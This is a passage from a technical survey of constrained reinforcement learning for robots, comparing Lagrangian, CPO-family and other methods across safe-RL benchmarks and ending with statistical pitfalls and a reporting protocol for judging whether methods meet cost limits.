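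with $\lambda$ kept between zero and a fixed maximum. In the warehouse, both changes act as friction on the spring-like swings between too many fast trips and too few, so the policy settles down. The decay also moves the resting point, because the multiplier stays constant only if cost exceeds the limit by $\tau\lambda$. With $\tau=0.1$ that is an excess of about 0.01, and a smaller $\tau$ brings the policy closer to the limit but damps the swings more slowly. Müller and colleagues choose $\tau$ according to the number of episodes and prove that the positive-part regret then grows more slowly than $K$. In their simulations of small problems, the ordinary Lagrangian method kept violating the limit and compensating for it later, so the cancellation is a practical problem as well as a gap in the proofs.

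### Guarantees of zero violation

A slowly growing regret still permits violations, particularly early on. To rule them out, an agent must know a safe policy from the start. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume it has one whose cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit $d$. The agent repeats this policy until a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $d$. It then chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit.

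In the warehouse, the robot would take the slow route until its pessimistic estimate of that route's cost fell below 15. It would then take the fast route with a small probability, which it would raise as its estimates improved. With a probability the designer chooses in advance, such as 99%, no policy in the entire run exceeds the limit. This caution slows learning. The bound on lost reward contains the factor $1/(d-c_0)$, so its main term would be 20 times as large if the slow route cost 24 instead of 5.

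A second algorithm requires only that a strictly safe policy exists and that its cost is known. It trains against a tighter limit than the real one and relaxes it as data accumulate. The total violation then stays below a constant, however long the agent trains. But safe episodes can still cancel unsafe ones, because the total is the signed sum, set to zero if negative. The constant is also large. Even for a toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a safety margin of 1, its main term is about 200 million before constant and logarithmic factors. One episode can add at most 10, so the bound rules out no amount of violation in roughly the first 20 million episodes.

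The benchmark algorithms cannot use these guarantees, mainly because the proofs require finitely many states and actions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues derive the pessimistic estimates from counts of how often the agent has tried each action in each state. A simulated robot with continuous positions and speeds practically never returns to exactly the same state, so these counts would never build up. A safe starting policy is easier to obtain, since standing still incurs no cost in many tasks, but it helps only if the agent can also bound the cost of policies that differ from it. The usual algorithms start with a random network and have no such bound. Ray and colleagues add that standard methods without a model or a memory of past steps must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

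Recent work extends the idea to continuous problems by replacing the counts with a model of how the robot moves. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a set of plausible models and accept a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit under all of them. They assume that the true dynamics lie within a known distance of an initial model, and that at least one policy is safe under every model within that distance. Under these assumptions, the expected cost of every policy played in training stays within the limit with high probability. They say that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without such prior knowledge, because nothing can certify the first policy as safe.

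The theory may also require very many sampled models, since the number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable added 1 to the exponent, a robot with 12 variables would need about half a million models for 95% confidence. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough in practice. On two simulated balancing tasks, their agent stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model did not. They also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive around a stack of tyres, using neural networks that the proof does not cover. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed safe throughout, but it had first learned from recorded drives, which a standard Safety Gym or CRAX run does not have.

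## What the large comparisons found

The first large comparison, in Safety Gym, found that methods with a Lagrange multiplier kept close to the cost limit but gave up most of the return, while CPO kept most of the return but exceeded the limit. Later comparisons covered more methods and more kinds of robot, and the latest trained its simplest robot for 50 times as many steps. Much of the first result has held up, but some rankings depend heavily on the suite. For example, FOCOPS did poorly on navigation in 2023 but was among the best at it in 2026.

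### CPO against the Lagrangian methods

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms in the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, with three seeds per environment and a cost limit of 25. PPO and TRPO optimized reward alone, while PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO were designed to keep costs within the limit. Training lasted 10 million steps for the Point and Car robots and 100 million for the four-legged Doggo.

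CPO kept 78% of unconstrained PPO's return, while PPO-Lagrangian kept only 24%. But PPO-Lagrangian's normalised violation was 0.026, compared with 0.593 for CPO, which means that CPO's excess cost averaged 59% of PPO's. These results contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, although Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers.

Ray and colleagues blame the approximations in CPO's update and infer that their environments are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. Their version also lacked the learned failure predictor that helped shape the costs in the original experiments, so the two results come from slightly different methods.

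The averages also combine very different robots and difficulty levels. In the table, each entry gives the normalised return and then the normalised violation.

| | Point | Car | Doggo | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.03 | 0.13 / 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 / 0.01 | 0.37 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.51 / 0.02 | 0.15 / 0.01 |
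| CPO | 1.01 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.36 | 0.55 / 1.07 | 0.95 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.43 |

With Doggo, the Lagrangian methods stayed near the limit but made almost no progress on the tasks, and CPO exceeded the limit by more than PPO did. PPO earned high returns, so the robot can learn to walk and do its tasks, but the constrained methods did not learn to do so safely.

At level 2, where the unsafe elements are denser, the return of the Lagrangian methods fell by about two thirds. CPO's normalised violation also fell, but that doesn't mean its policies became safer, because the score divides by PPO's excess cost, which rose sharply at level 2.

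### Speed limits and obstacles

*Safety-Gymnasium* compared eight constrained methods with PPO on 20 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks, again with a limit of 25 and with scores averaged over three seeds. Five of the eight were not in the Safety Gym comparison: PPO with a PID multiplier, RCPO, FOCOPS, PCPO and CUP. PCPO takes a step that raises reward, then projects the policy back towards the feasible set. CUP is a related method that needs only ordinary gradient steps.

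The next table summarizes the published scores. It gives return as a fraction of PPO's, taking the median over tasks because one extreme score would distort the mean.

| Method | Navigation: return | Navigation: tasks over the limit (of 20) | Velocity: return | Velocity: tasks over the limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 | 6 | 0.56 | 1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.66 | 12 | 0.56 | 2 |
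| PPO with PID multiplier | 0.12 | 11 | 0.62 | 0 |
| RCPO | 0.55 | 13 | 0.53 | 0 |
| CPO | 0.57 | 12 | 0.52 | 0 |
| PCPO | 0.25 | 11 | 0.44 | 0 |
| CUP | 0.25 | 9 | 0.57 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 0.30 | 13 | 0.53 | 1 |

The methods performed similarly on the velocity tasks. On the Ant task, seven of the eight reached between 51% and 55% of PPO's return. Across the six tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, and its return was 45% lower.

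Four of the 48 entries in the paper's results for the velocity tasks exceed the cost limit, although the paper states that all the safe algorithms kept their average episodic cost within it. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 1.01 times the limit on HalfCheetah and 2.38 times on Humanoid. PPO-Lagrangian reached 1.11 times the limit on Swimmer, and FOCOPS reached 1.30. The statement is true only of each method's average over the six tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's average was 0.98 times the limit because low costs on other tasks offset its Humanoid policy, which broke the speed limit on about 60 steps per episode. The paper also calls the differences in reward negligible, which is fair for Ant but not for Swimmer, where returns ranged from 47% to 91% of PPO's.

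Navigation was much harder, and the eight methods exceeded the limit in 87 of 160 cases. All eight exceeded it in RacecarButton1, where a racing car has to press the right buttons. In PointButton1, only the PID method stayed within the limit, and its return was zero. *Safety-Gymnasium* links this variation to the randomness of the navigation tasks, whose layouts change every episode.

No single method did best on the navigation tasks. If a win means the highest return within the limit, as in CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO won four tasks each, CPO won three, and the PID method and CUP won two each. PCPO and FOCOPS won none.

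CPO's results fit Ray and colleagues' explanation for its failure. It met the limit on all six velocity tasks, where the layout never changes, and exceeded it on 12 of the 20 navigation tasks. The multi-agent tasks, in which several learners control one body, complicate this explanation. The multi-agent version of CPO exceeded the limit on four of seven velocity tasks, while the multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian met it on all seven.

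### Which robots suit which methods

*GUARD*, also from 2023, set the target cost to zero and built all seven of its constrained methods on TRPO. It reports results for 45 combinations of robot, task and hazard, with two seeds each. Training took 6 million steps for the simpler robots and 30 million for the more complex ones.

Besides Lagrangian methods and relatives of CPO, the comparison included two methods that correct each action before the robot carries it out. One of them, the safety layer, learns how cost changes with the action and replaces a dangerous action with the nearest one that it predicts to be safe. These are some of the results for reaching goals among eight hazards, with return before cost:

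| Robot | TRPO (no limit) | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2 / 7.5 | 25.5 / 2.5 | 25.9 / 3.2 | 19.1 / 3.5 |
| Ant | 59.4 / 8.0 | 35.0 / 2.8 | 60.2 / 8.1 | 24.1 / 46.0 |
| Humanoid | 11.7 / 8.2 | 6.1 / 7.7 | 12.0 / 6.1 | 9.2 / 10.1 |
| Three-joint arm | 19.9 / 23.9 | 6.1 / 2.1 | 16.3 / 22.1 | 4.2 / 0.5 |

With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both cut the cost by more than half and lost almost no return. With Ant, CPO behaved like an unconstrained method, and the safety layer had nearly six times the cost of plain TRPO. The safety layer assumes that cost changes linearly with the action, a poor approximation for a body like Ant's. It works much better for the three-joint arm, where it had the lowest cost of any method. With Humanoid, CPO had both a higher return and a lower cost than TRPO-Lagrangian, the reverse of their usual order.

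The paper draws two conflicting conclusions about methods that correct actions. One passage says they reduce cost better than CPO and the Lagrangian methods, but another ranks them last for safety. The results above support the first claim for the three-joint arm and the second for Ant and Humanoid. With only two seeds, small differences such as those for Humanoid are weak evidence.

None of the methods in the table reached the target of zero. But plain TRPO's cost was already below 25 for all four robots, so the other suites' limit of 25 would have had no effect. GUARD's experiments measure how far a method can reduce a fairly low cost, and their rankings may not match those from a task where the unconstrained policy has a cost of 100.

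Other constraints concern the robot's own body. In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (2023), Lee, Schroth and colleagues note that even accurate simulations often leave out the physical limits of a real robot. They put those limits into a CMDP and compared constrained algorithms to find ones suitable for practical use. The conference version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), evaluates five algorithms on four-legged walking. Such constraints are closer to those in the velocity tasks than to those in navigation tasks with hazards, so navigation scores may be a poor guide to choosing a method for them.

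### Longer training in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons in June 2026. They trained PPO and seven cost-aware methods on eight tasks at three levels, with ten seeds and 500 million steps per run. The cost limit was 25 throughout.

| Method | Wins | Tasks within the limit (of 24) | Highest cost on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 (71%) | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 (83%) | 32.5 |
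| CRPO | 3 | 14 (58%) | 36.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 (96%) | 25.3 |
| PPO (no limit) | 2 | 3 (12%) | 1,244.7 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 19 (79%) | 26.5 |
| PPO with fixed cost penalty | 1 | 12 (50%) | 418.0 |
| Sauté | 1 | 6 (25%) | 480.5 |

P3O exceeded the limit on seven tasks, but the last column shows that its costs there were all between 25.2 and 29.0. Sauté often exceeded the limit by a very large amount. A designer who could accept an average cost of 30 would consider P3O feasible on all 24 tasks and would have little reason to choose PPO-Lagrangian for its better safety percentage.

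PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in almost every case, but it earned a smaller share of PPO's return as difficulty rose. Averaged over the eight tasks, that share was 69% at the first level, 41% at the second and 24% at the third. The pattern that Ray and colleagues found in Safety Gym therefore persists with fifty times as much training, at least for this method.

Other methods sometimes showed no trade-off between reward and cost. At the second level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had a reward of 73.3 and a cost of 24.6, while PPO had a reward of 30.0 and a cost of 97.3. PPO probably learned this task badly, since Sauté had an even higher cost (126.9) but about twice PPO's reward (61.3).

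FOCOPS was strongest on Goal, Push and the robot arm, and very weak at making legged robots move forward. On the easiest Humanoid Velocity task, its return was 4% of PPO's. Changing one general PPO setting put three other methods ahead of it on Push.

#### Cameras, easier starting points and stored data

In all of these results, the policy receives numbers that describe its body and surroundings. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on the first level with small camera images, either from the robot's own viewpoint or from outside. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four learned anything useful. PPO failed on these tasks even though it ignores the safety constraints, so the obstacle there is learning from images at all.

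The other three tasks were Goal, Push and Circle with the Point robot. Every method earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from numerical observations, and still less from the outside view. None of them learned to push the block from the outside view. The cost limit was also harder to meet with images, and safe learning from images remains largely unsolved in CRAX.

Two other experiments tested ways to make the hardest level easier to learn. Training on the first two levels beforehand helped in Pathway and Height, and in Reach for every method except the PID one, but it did not help in Goal. Starting from a trained PPO policy and adding the constraint afterwards helped only in Pathway, where the usual training gives overly cautious policies that leave much of their cost budget unused. In Reach, a policy that had learned to ignore the hazards was hard to correct, and every method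 except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit.

Methods that reuse stored experience performed about as well as those that learn only from fresh data. SAC with a Lagrange multiplier met the cost limit on all four tasks tested. On Humanoid Height it earned a reward of 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Point Goal and Ant Velocity it earned less than PPO-Lagrangian, but its costs were far lower, at 5.4 and 0.4.

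### Gains reported by newer methods

Papers that propose a new method usually report that it beats the methods in these tables. Several from late 2025 and 2026 report this on Safety-Gymnasium, but they use different tasks, limits and measures, so their gains are hard to compare.

Wagner and colleagues ran ten older methods on level 2 tasks, with the limit always set to zero. They kept the main setting of their own method, SB-TRPO, the same on every task, so its results are less likely to depend on careful tuning. But a limit of zero is a severe test for methods whose theory assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit. Belouadah and colleagues reported faster recovery and higher return for CSPO on five locomotion and four navigation tasks, with baselines that included PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS. Moghimi and Ávila Pires likewise reported better results than older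 methods on all sixteen of their navigation tasks.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (November 2026) measures safety by the share of episodes that violate the constraint, not by average cost. It compares its method, CCPO, with baselines including CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CUP, FOCOPS and P3O on the Goal task with Point, Car, Doggo and a racing car, using five seeds. With Car and Doggo, CCPO violated the constraint in fewer than 0.5% of episodes, and its return was close to that of the best baseline. With the racing car, it violated the constraint less often than two recent competitors but also had a lower return.

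A violation rate below 0.5% is a much stronger result than an average cost just under a limit. One agent that Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained kept its average cost within the limit even though more than a third of its episodes exceeded it. The comparison of returns is harder to interpret, especially for Doggo. In the 2023 results from Safety-Gymnasium, the best return on DoggoGoal1 among methods that stayed within the cost limit was only 30% of PPO's, so a new method could match the best baseline there and still reach few goals.

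*PPO-EAL* (2026) uses other simulated tasks: balancing one or two poles on a cart, reaching with a seven-joint arm, and walking on four legs. The method adds a quadratic penalty for violations to PPO's objective, alongside a Lagrange multiplier. The paper reports more precise control of cost and higher reward than comparable methods. Balancing poles differs greatly from avoiding randomly placed hazards, so the results are mainly evidence about control problems with a fixed layout.

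### What recurs and what reverses

One of the most consistent findings is that CPO gets higher returns at the expense of safety. In Safety Gym and in the navigation tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, it got higher returns than PPO-Lagrangian but exceeded the limit by more or on more tasks. *GUARD* found the same tendency for robots with many joints, though not for all of them. CRAX does not include CPO, so it is unknown whether 500 million steps of training would change this.

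PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on fewer navigation tasks than any other method in Safety-Gymnasium and on fewer tasks than any other in CRAX, but it won few tasks in either suite. Adding PID control did not make the final policies feasible more often. In Safety-Gymnasium, the PID version exceeded the limit on 11 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for the plain version. In CRAX, it exceeded the limit on 5 tasks, compared with 1, though never by more than 1.5.

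Legged robots have remained difficult. PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing with Doggo in Safety Gym. Four years later, it earned 9% or less of PPO's return on three of Doggo's four tasks, and 77% on the fourth, Circle, while staying within the limit. In the hardest Lift task in CRAX, no method that stayed within the limit learned to walk.

The results for FOCOPS and Sauté varied so much between suites that neither method's name alone is enough to predict how it will behave in a new one. FOCOPS showed the clearest reversal. In Safety-Gymnasium, it won no navigation task, exceeded the cost limit on 13 of the 20, and earned 71% of PPO's return on Humanoid with a speed limit. In CRAX, it was the strongest method on Goal and Push, but its Humanoid barely moved. Sauté changed almost as much. On Point Goal, it had an average cost of 20.0 and a low return in OmniSafe's results, but a cost of 94.0 and a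 return close to PPO's in CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues found that changing only the discount on Sauté's budget could make it either ignore the limit or earn almost nothing.

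## Seeds, tuning and code in a fair comparison

Two research groups can run the same algorithm on the same task and publish very different scores. The scores depend on the random seeds, settings unrelated to safety, the software library and how each group combines its runs into a single score. Researchers have measured each of these effects, and several are larger than the gaps between methods in the benchmark tables.

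### How far a few runs can mislead

A seed determines the network's starting weights, the episode layouts and the random part of every action. To see how much this matters, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight of their methods with 20 seeds on each of the easiest CRAX tasks. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval for final return and cost averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, the number used for their main tables, it was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but still about 30% on Push, Pathway and Lift. On the hardest tasks, some runs never learn a useful policy.

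A narrow interval can also result from chance. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. The CRAX tuning experiments suggest how far off three runs can be. They include runs of each method at its default settings, with three seeds and the usual 500 million steps. On the easiest Reach task, P3O had an average return of 31.4 in these runs and 98.6 over ten seeds in the main results. On Push, FOCOPS scored 52.8 in these runs and 64.3 in the main results. The paper lists the same settings for both experiments, so chance is the simplest explanation, though an unlisted difference could have contributed.

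Statistical tests help, but they can be wrong. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two algorithms on a simulated running robot, with five seeds each. Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of results to have different spreads, gave a p-value of 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05, although the algorithms had the same true performance. At that threshold, one test in 20 gives a false positive when there is no real difference, and a benchmark table can involve many tests. The seven cost-aware methods in CRAX form 21 pairs on each of 24 tasks, or 504 comparisons in total. If none of the methods differed, about 25 of these would still look significant. The simplest correction, which Colas and colleagues describe, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests.

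Very small samples can also prevent a test from detecting a real difference. There are only 20 ways to split six runs into two groups of three, so a test that compares the observed split with all the others cannot give a p-value below 0.05, however large the difference is.

### Five runs or a thousand

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, are much more pessimistic than the CRAX study. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 classic environments to closely approximate each algorithm's true performance. They then treated small samples of these runs as separate studies and combined each algorithm's scores across all environments into one number, mostly between 0 and 1. With 100 seeds per environment, the confidence intervals were still about 0.15 wide. They conclude that telling the algorithms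 apart could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. They also found that bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, could miss the true value too often with fewer than 50 to 100 seeds.

Tomilin and colleagues, by contrast, found little gain after five seeds. The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. The CRAX study measured how quickly an interval shrinks. Beyond the first few runs, halving it takes about four times as many, so shrinking 22% to 5% would take around 100 seeds. Whether that is worth the computing time depends on how far apart the methods are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two methods whose runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each method needs roughly

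$$n\approx 16\,\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\Big)^2$$

runs. Suppose the standard deviation is 40% of each method's mean, which is about what a 30% interval at ten runs implies. On the easiest Push task, FOCOPS had 2.4 times the return of the next best safe method, and about five runs each would be enough to separate them. On the easiest Pathway task, P3O led by less than half a percent, and confirming that lead would take more than 100,000 runs each.

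Jordan and colleagues also found that the number of seeds needed depends on the performance gap between algorithms. Comparing three well-separated algorithms took far fewer seeds than comparing the three best, which performed similarly. A study with ten seeds can therefore support a claim that one method is much better than another on a task, but usually not a complete ranking.

### Reruns with the same seed

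Two runs with the same seed may give different results, so the seed lists that researchers often publish may not let others repeat an experiment exactly. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, which tests whether an image-recognition model can help PPO-Lagrangian avoid collisions, reports five pairs of runs with identical seeds and settings on a Safety-Gymnasium racing task. Returns within a pair differed by up to 47%. In four of the five pairs, one run's cost was at some point more than twice the other's.

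On a harder level of the same task, the paper compares two complete sets of five runs, again with matching seeds and a cost limit of 25. One seed ended with a cost of 32.6 in the first set and 12.1 in the second. Four of the five runs met the limit in the first set, and all five met it in the second.

In the hardest setting of the MetaDrive driving simulator, the new method reduced the share of episodes with a cost above 100 from 31.6% to 19.4%. This drop of 12.2 percentage points, measured over ten seeds, is the paper's main result. When the researchers trained four of those seeds again with the same settings, the share changed by 11.5 points, which is nearly as much. They conclude that the direction of the improvement is detectable but its size is uncertain.

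Comparing two methods seed by seed removes less noise than it appears to, because the same seed can produce different runs. MetaDrive draws new traffic at every reset, whatever the scenario seed, and Bullet-Safety-Gym does not reproduce the starting state when a user requests the same seed again. Parallel hardware can also add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow over a million steps.

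### One algorithm in several libraries

A paper describes an algorithm in a few equations, and programmers choose the remaining details. *Safety-Gymnasium* compares its own library, SafePO, with older code on four navigation tasks and six velocity tasks. The table gives the ratio of return to cost for each version.

| Library | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
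| SafePO | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Safety Starter Agents (OpenAI) | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.41 | – |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms (Gronauer) | 0.17 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Original FOCOPS code | – | – | – | 0.39 |

By this ratio, CPO ranks above TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO but below it in the other two libraries that include both algorithms. The ratio is a poor way to rank constrained methods, but the separate averages differ just as much. CPO's average cost was 0.90 times the limit in SafePO, 1.73 times in OpenAI's code and 1.49 times in Gronauer's. The algorithm would therefore look safe on average in SafePO and clearly unsafe in the other two.

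No library was best on every task. On the Humanoid velocity task, PPO-Lagrangian reached 72% of PPO's return in SafePO but only 7% in OpenAI's code. On PointGoal1, OpenAI's version got a higher return (66% of PPO's, compared with 47%) and stayed within the limit, while SafePO's exceeded it by half. SafePO's developers ran this comparison themselves, with three seeds, and chance and different default settings probably explain part of the gaps.

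Small coding decisions can affect the results. CRAX passes each action through a function that keeps it within the motors' range. OmniSafe draws actions without bounds and the simulator then clips them, but the reward function still penalises the original, oversized action. In the Ant velocity comparison, the untrained policy therefore started with a return of about −10 in CRAX and −175 in OmniSafe. The gap closed during training, but a measure that averages return over the whole run would include it.

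### Settings that have nothing to do with safety

Tomilin and colleagues took their default PPO settings from a library whose developers had tuned them for robots without constraints. They then varied one setting at a time on three tasks. These are the returns on the easiest Push task, after 300 million steps and with three seeds:

| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PID version | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
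| Defaults | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clipping range 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | Does not use it |
| Randomness bonus 0.02 instead of 0.005 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| Learning rate 0.001 instead of 0.0005 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |

The clipping range limits how far PPO changes the policy in one update, and the randomness bonus rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Changing either one moves FOCOPS from first place to last, even though neither is part of the cost constraint and every average cost in the table was between 24.2 and 25.9.

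The third row also shows why identical settings for every method do not make a comparison fair. The larger randomness bonus more than doubled the returns of the three PPO-based methods but cut that of FOCOPS by 40%. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered a weight specific to FOCOPS, which keeps its new policy close to the old one, its return rose to 71.2 after 500 million steps. With some tuning on both sides, the PPO-based methods lead by about 10, whereas FOCOPS has a clear lead under the default settings. The main CRAX tables use the defaults, so the large lead they report for FOCOPS on this task is partly due to those settings.

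Weak baselines make a new method look good in the same way. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* compares its method with two versions of PPO-Lagrangian on the harder racing level. The version with matching settings updated its network 40 times on each batch of data and started with a multiplier of 0.001, while the other made 10 updates and started at zero. The share of episodes with a cost above 100 was 2.5% for the matched version, 18.3% for the unmatched one and 8.0% for the new method. The new method is 10.3 percentage points better than the unmatched baseline but 5.5 points worse than the matched one. The baselines had only two and three training runs, with different seeds, so the settings may not account for the whole difference between them.

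### Sampled or deterministic actions

The best policy under a cost limit may have to choose actions at random, but many researchers turn this randomness off for testing. They use the policy's most probable action or its average action instead, so they test a different policy from the one the algorithm trained.

In the warehouse, the best policy under a cost limit of 25 takes the fast route in 36% of episodes. When tested deterministically, it always takes the slow route, with a cost of 5 and a reward of 4, so the algorithm looks too cautious. Under a limit of 40, the best policy takes the fast route in 64% of episodes. When tested deterministically, it always takes the fast route, with a cost of 60, so the same algorithm looks unsafe.

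For a robot with continuous controls, removing the randomness from its actions can hide a violation. Suppose a running robot has a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second, and with sampled actions its speed varies around an average of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. It breaks the limit on about 115 of 1,000 steps. Without the randomness, it runs at a steady 2.5 and the test records no violations.

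*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* trained its MetaDrive policies with sampled actions and tested them with deterministic ones. In the hardest setting, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 40.9 at the end of training and 149.8 in the test. The paper's new method had 43.8 and 105.1, so the ranking reversed. The tests also used fixed traffic, which may explain some of the change.

Tests in which the policy samples its actions need more repetition. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) examined a benchmark in which trained agents defend a simulated computer network. Its evaluation script sets the environment's seed but not the policy's. For one leading agent, which scores about −191, they attribute 88.9% of the variance between episodes to the agent's own random choices. Two tests of the same policy on the same 100 environment seeds differed by up to 14.9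 points, more than the 4.65 points between the top two entries on the leaderboard. Robot tasks may be less sensitive to single actions, and repeating the test with several policy seeds would show whether they are.

### Missing outliers and convenient checkpoints

The three-standard-deviation filter in OmniSafe's training plots removes episodes with unusually high or low return. Cost cannot fall below zero, so for cost the filter mostly removes the worst violations.

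Suppose 990 episodes have a cost of 20 each and ten have a cost of 700. The mean is 26.8, which violates a limit of 25. The standard deviation is about 68, so the filter deletes all ten high-cost episodes and the mean drops to 20. More generally, if a fraction $p$ of episodes has one high cost and the rest share a lower one, the high-cost episodes lie $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is more than three whenever $p$ is below 10%. The size of the high cost cancels out, so the filter would delete these episodes whether the excess is minor or catastrophic.

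Sometimes there is a good reason to exclude a run. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* excludes one that had saved only its initial, untrained policy. Including it would have raised that method's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1. The paper gives both figures, which lets readers judge the decision. A bad score is not a good reason to exclude a run, but Colas and colleagues note that some papers have reported only the average of their best runs.

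The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the policy that gets the final score, can also change which methods meet the cost limit. On the harder racing level, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 20.9 in the last round of training but 41.4 over the last ten rounds. CPO had 23.0 and 26.5, and the PID version had 22.8 and 22.3. All three meet the limit of 25 in the last round, but only the PID version meets it over the last ten.

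Choosing a checkpoint by its test score is worse than either fixed rule. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true cost of 27, and each measurement has a standard error of 2. The chance that at least one measures below 25 is 82%. The same thing can happen when researchers train with limits of 20, 22 and 24 and keep whichever policy passes the test at 25. Training with a stricter limit is a sensible precaution, but the chosen policy then needs a new test on episodes not used to choose it.

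Those episodes should also be new to the policy. In the MetaDrive experiments, the researchers requested test scenarios 10,000 to 10,049, but the software wrapped these numbers around to 0 through 49, which are in the training set. The paper therefore presents its results as performance on familiar kinds of road.

### Is the average cost really below 25?

PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO have 60 results between them on the CRAX Goal, Push, Circle and Reach tasks. In 33 of them, the average cost is between 24 and 26, so many of the safe and unsafe labels in the table depend on differences in average cost of less than 1.

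Suppose ten training runs produce ten policies whose costs have a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the mean is $5/\sqrt{10}\approx 1.58$, and the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{24-25}{1.58}\approx -0.63.$$

If the algorithm's true mean were exactly 25, ten runs would average 24 or less about 27% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true mean is $24+1.83\times 1.58\approx 26.9$, where 1.83 comes from the t-distribution for ten runs, so the data do not show that the algorithm meets the limit.

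With the same spread, the mean of ten runs would have to be 22.1 or lower to bring the upper bound below 25. If the mean stayed at 24, getting the bound below 25 would take 70 runs. The ten runs do not prove a violation either, and they still would not if their mean were 26. A table therefore needs a third label, "undecided", alongside "safe" and "unsafe".

Pooling the test episodes overstates precision, because all episodes from one policy share its particular faults. The data contain only ten independent examples of what the algorithm produces, one for each policy. If each of the ten policies ran for 128 episodes, and the cost of single episodes had a standard deviation of 20, treating the 1,280 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.56 and an upper bound of 24.9, and the algorithm would appear to pass.

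The t-test also assumes that the costs of different runs follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, and rare failures break this assumption. Suppose 95% of runs end with a cost of 20 and 5% with a cost of 200. The true mean is 29, but ten runs have a 60% chance of containing no failure. All ten would then have a cost of 20, and the estimated uncertainty in the mean would be zero.

The mean describes an algorithm's results across training runs, so a single policy can exceed the limit even when the mean is below it. In the original example, if the costs follow a bell curve with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 5, about 42% of training runs end with a policy above the limit. Anyone who plans to use one of these policies has to test it separately.

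### A reporting protocol

1. Train at least ten policies per method and task, and publish the return and cost of each one. P3O's average return on Reach was 31.4 over three runs and 98.6 over ten.
2. Check how many runs a claimed difference requires, and correct for the number of comparisons. Five runs could confirm the lead of FOCOPS on Push, but 100,000 would not confirm P3O's on Pathway.
3. Calculate confidence intervals across training runs, and label a method safe only if the upper bound on its cost is below the limit. A mean of 24 over ten runs can have an upper bound of 26.9.
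4. Name the library and version, and run at least one baseline in a second library. CPO's average cost was 0.90 times the limit in one library and 1.73 times in another.
5. Give every method, including the baselines, the same number of tuning trials, and publish all the settings tried. One change to the clipping range tripled PPO-Lagrangian's return on Push.
6. Repeat several runs with the same seed. In MetaDrive, this alone changed the share of very costly episodes by 11.5 points.
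7. Test constrained policies with sampled actions, set and publish the policy's seed, and give deterministic results separately. In the warehouse, a deterministic test can turn a cost of 25 into 5, or a cost of 40 into 60.
8. Keep every episode and every completed run in the averages, and give the result with and without any exclusion. A three-standard-deviation filter can delete almost a tenth of all episodes if they are equally bad.
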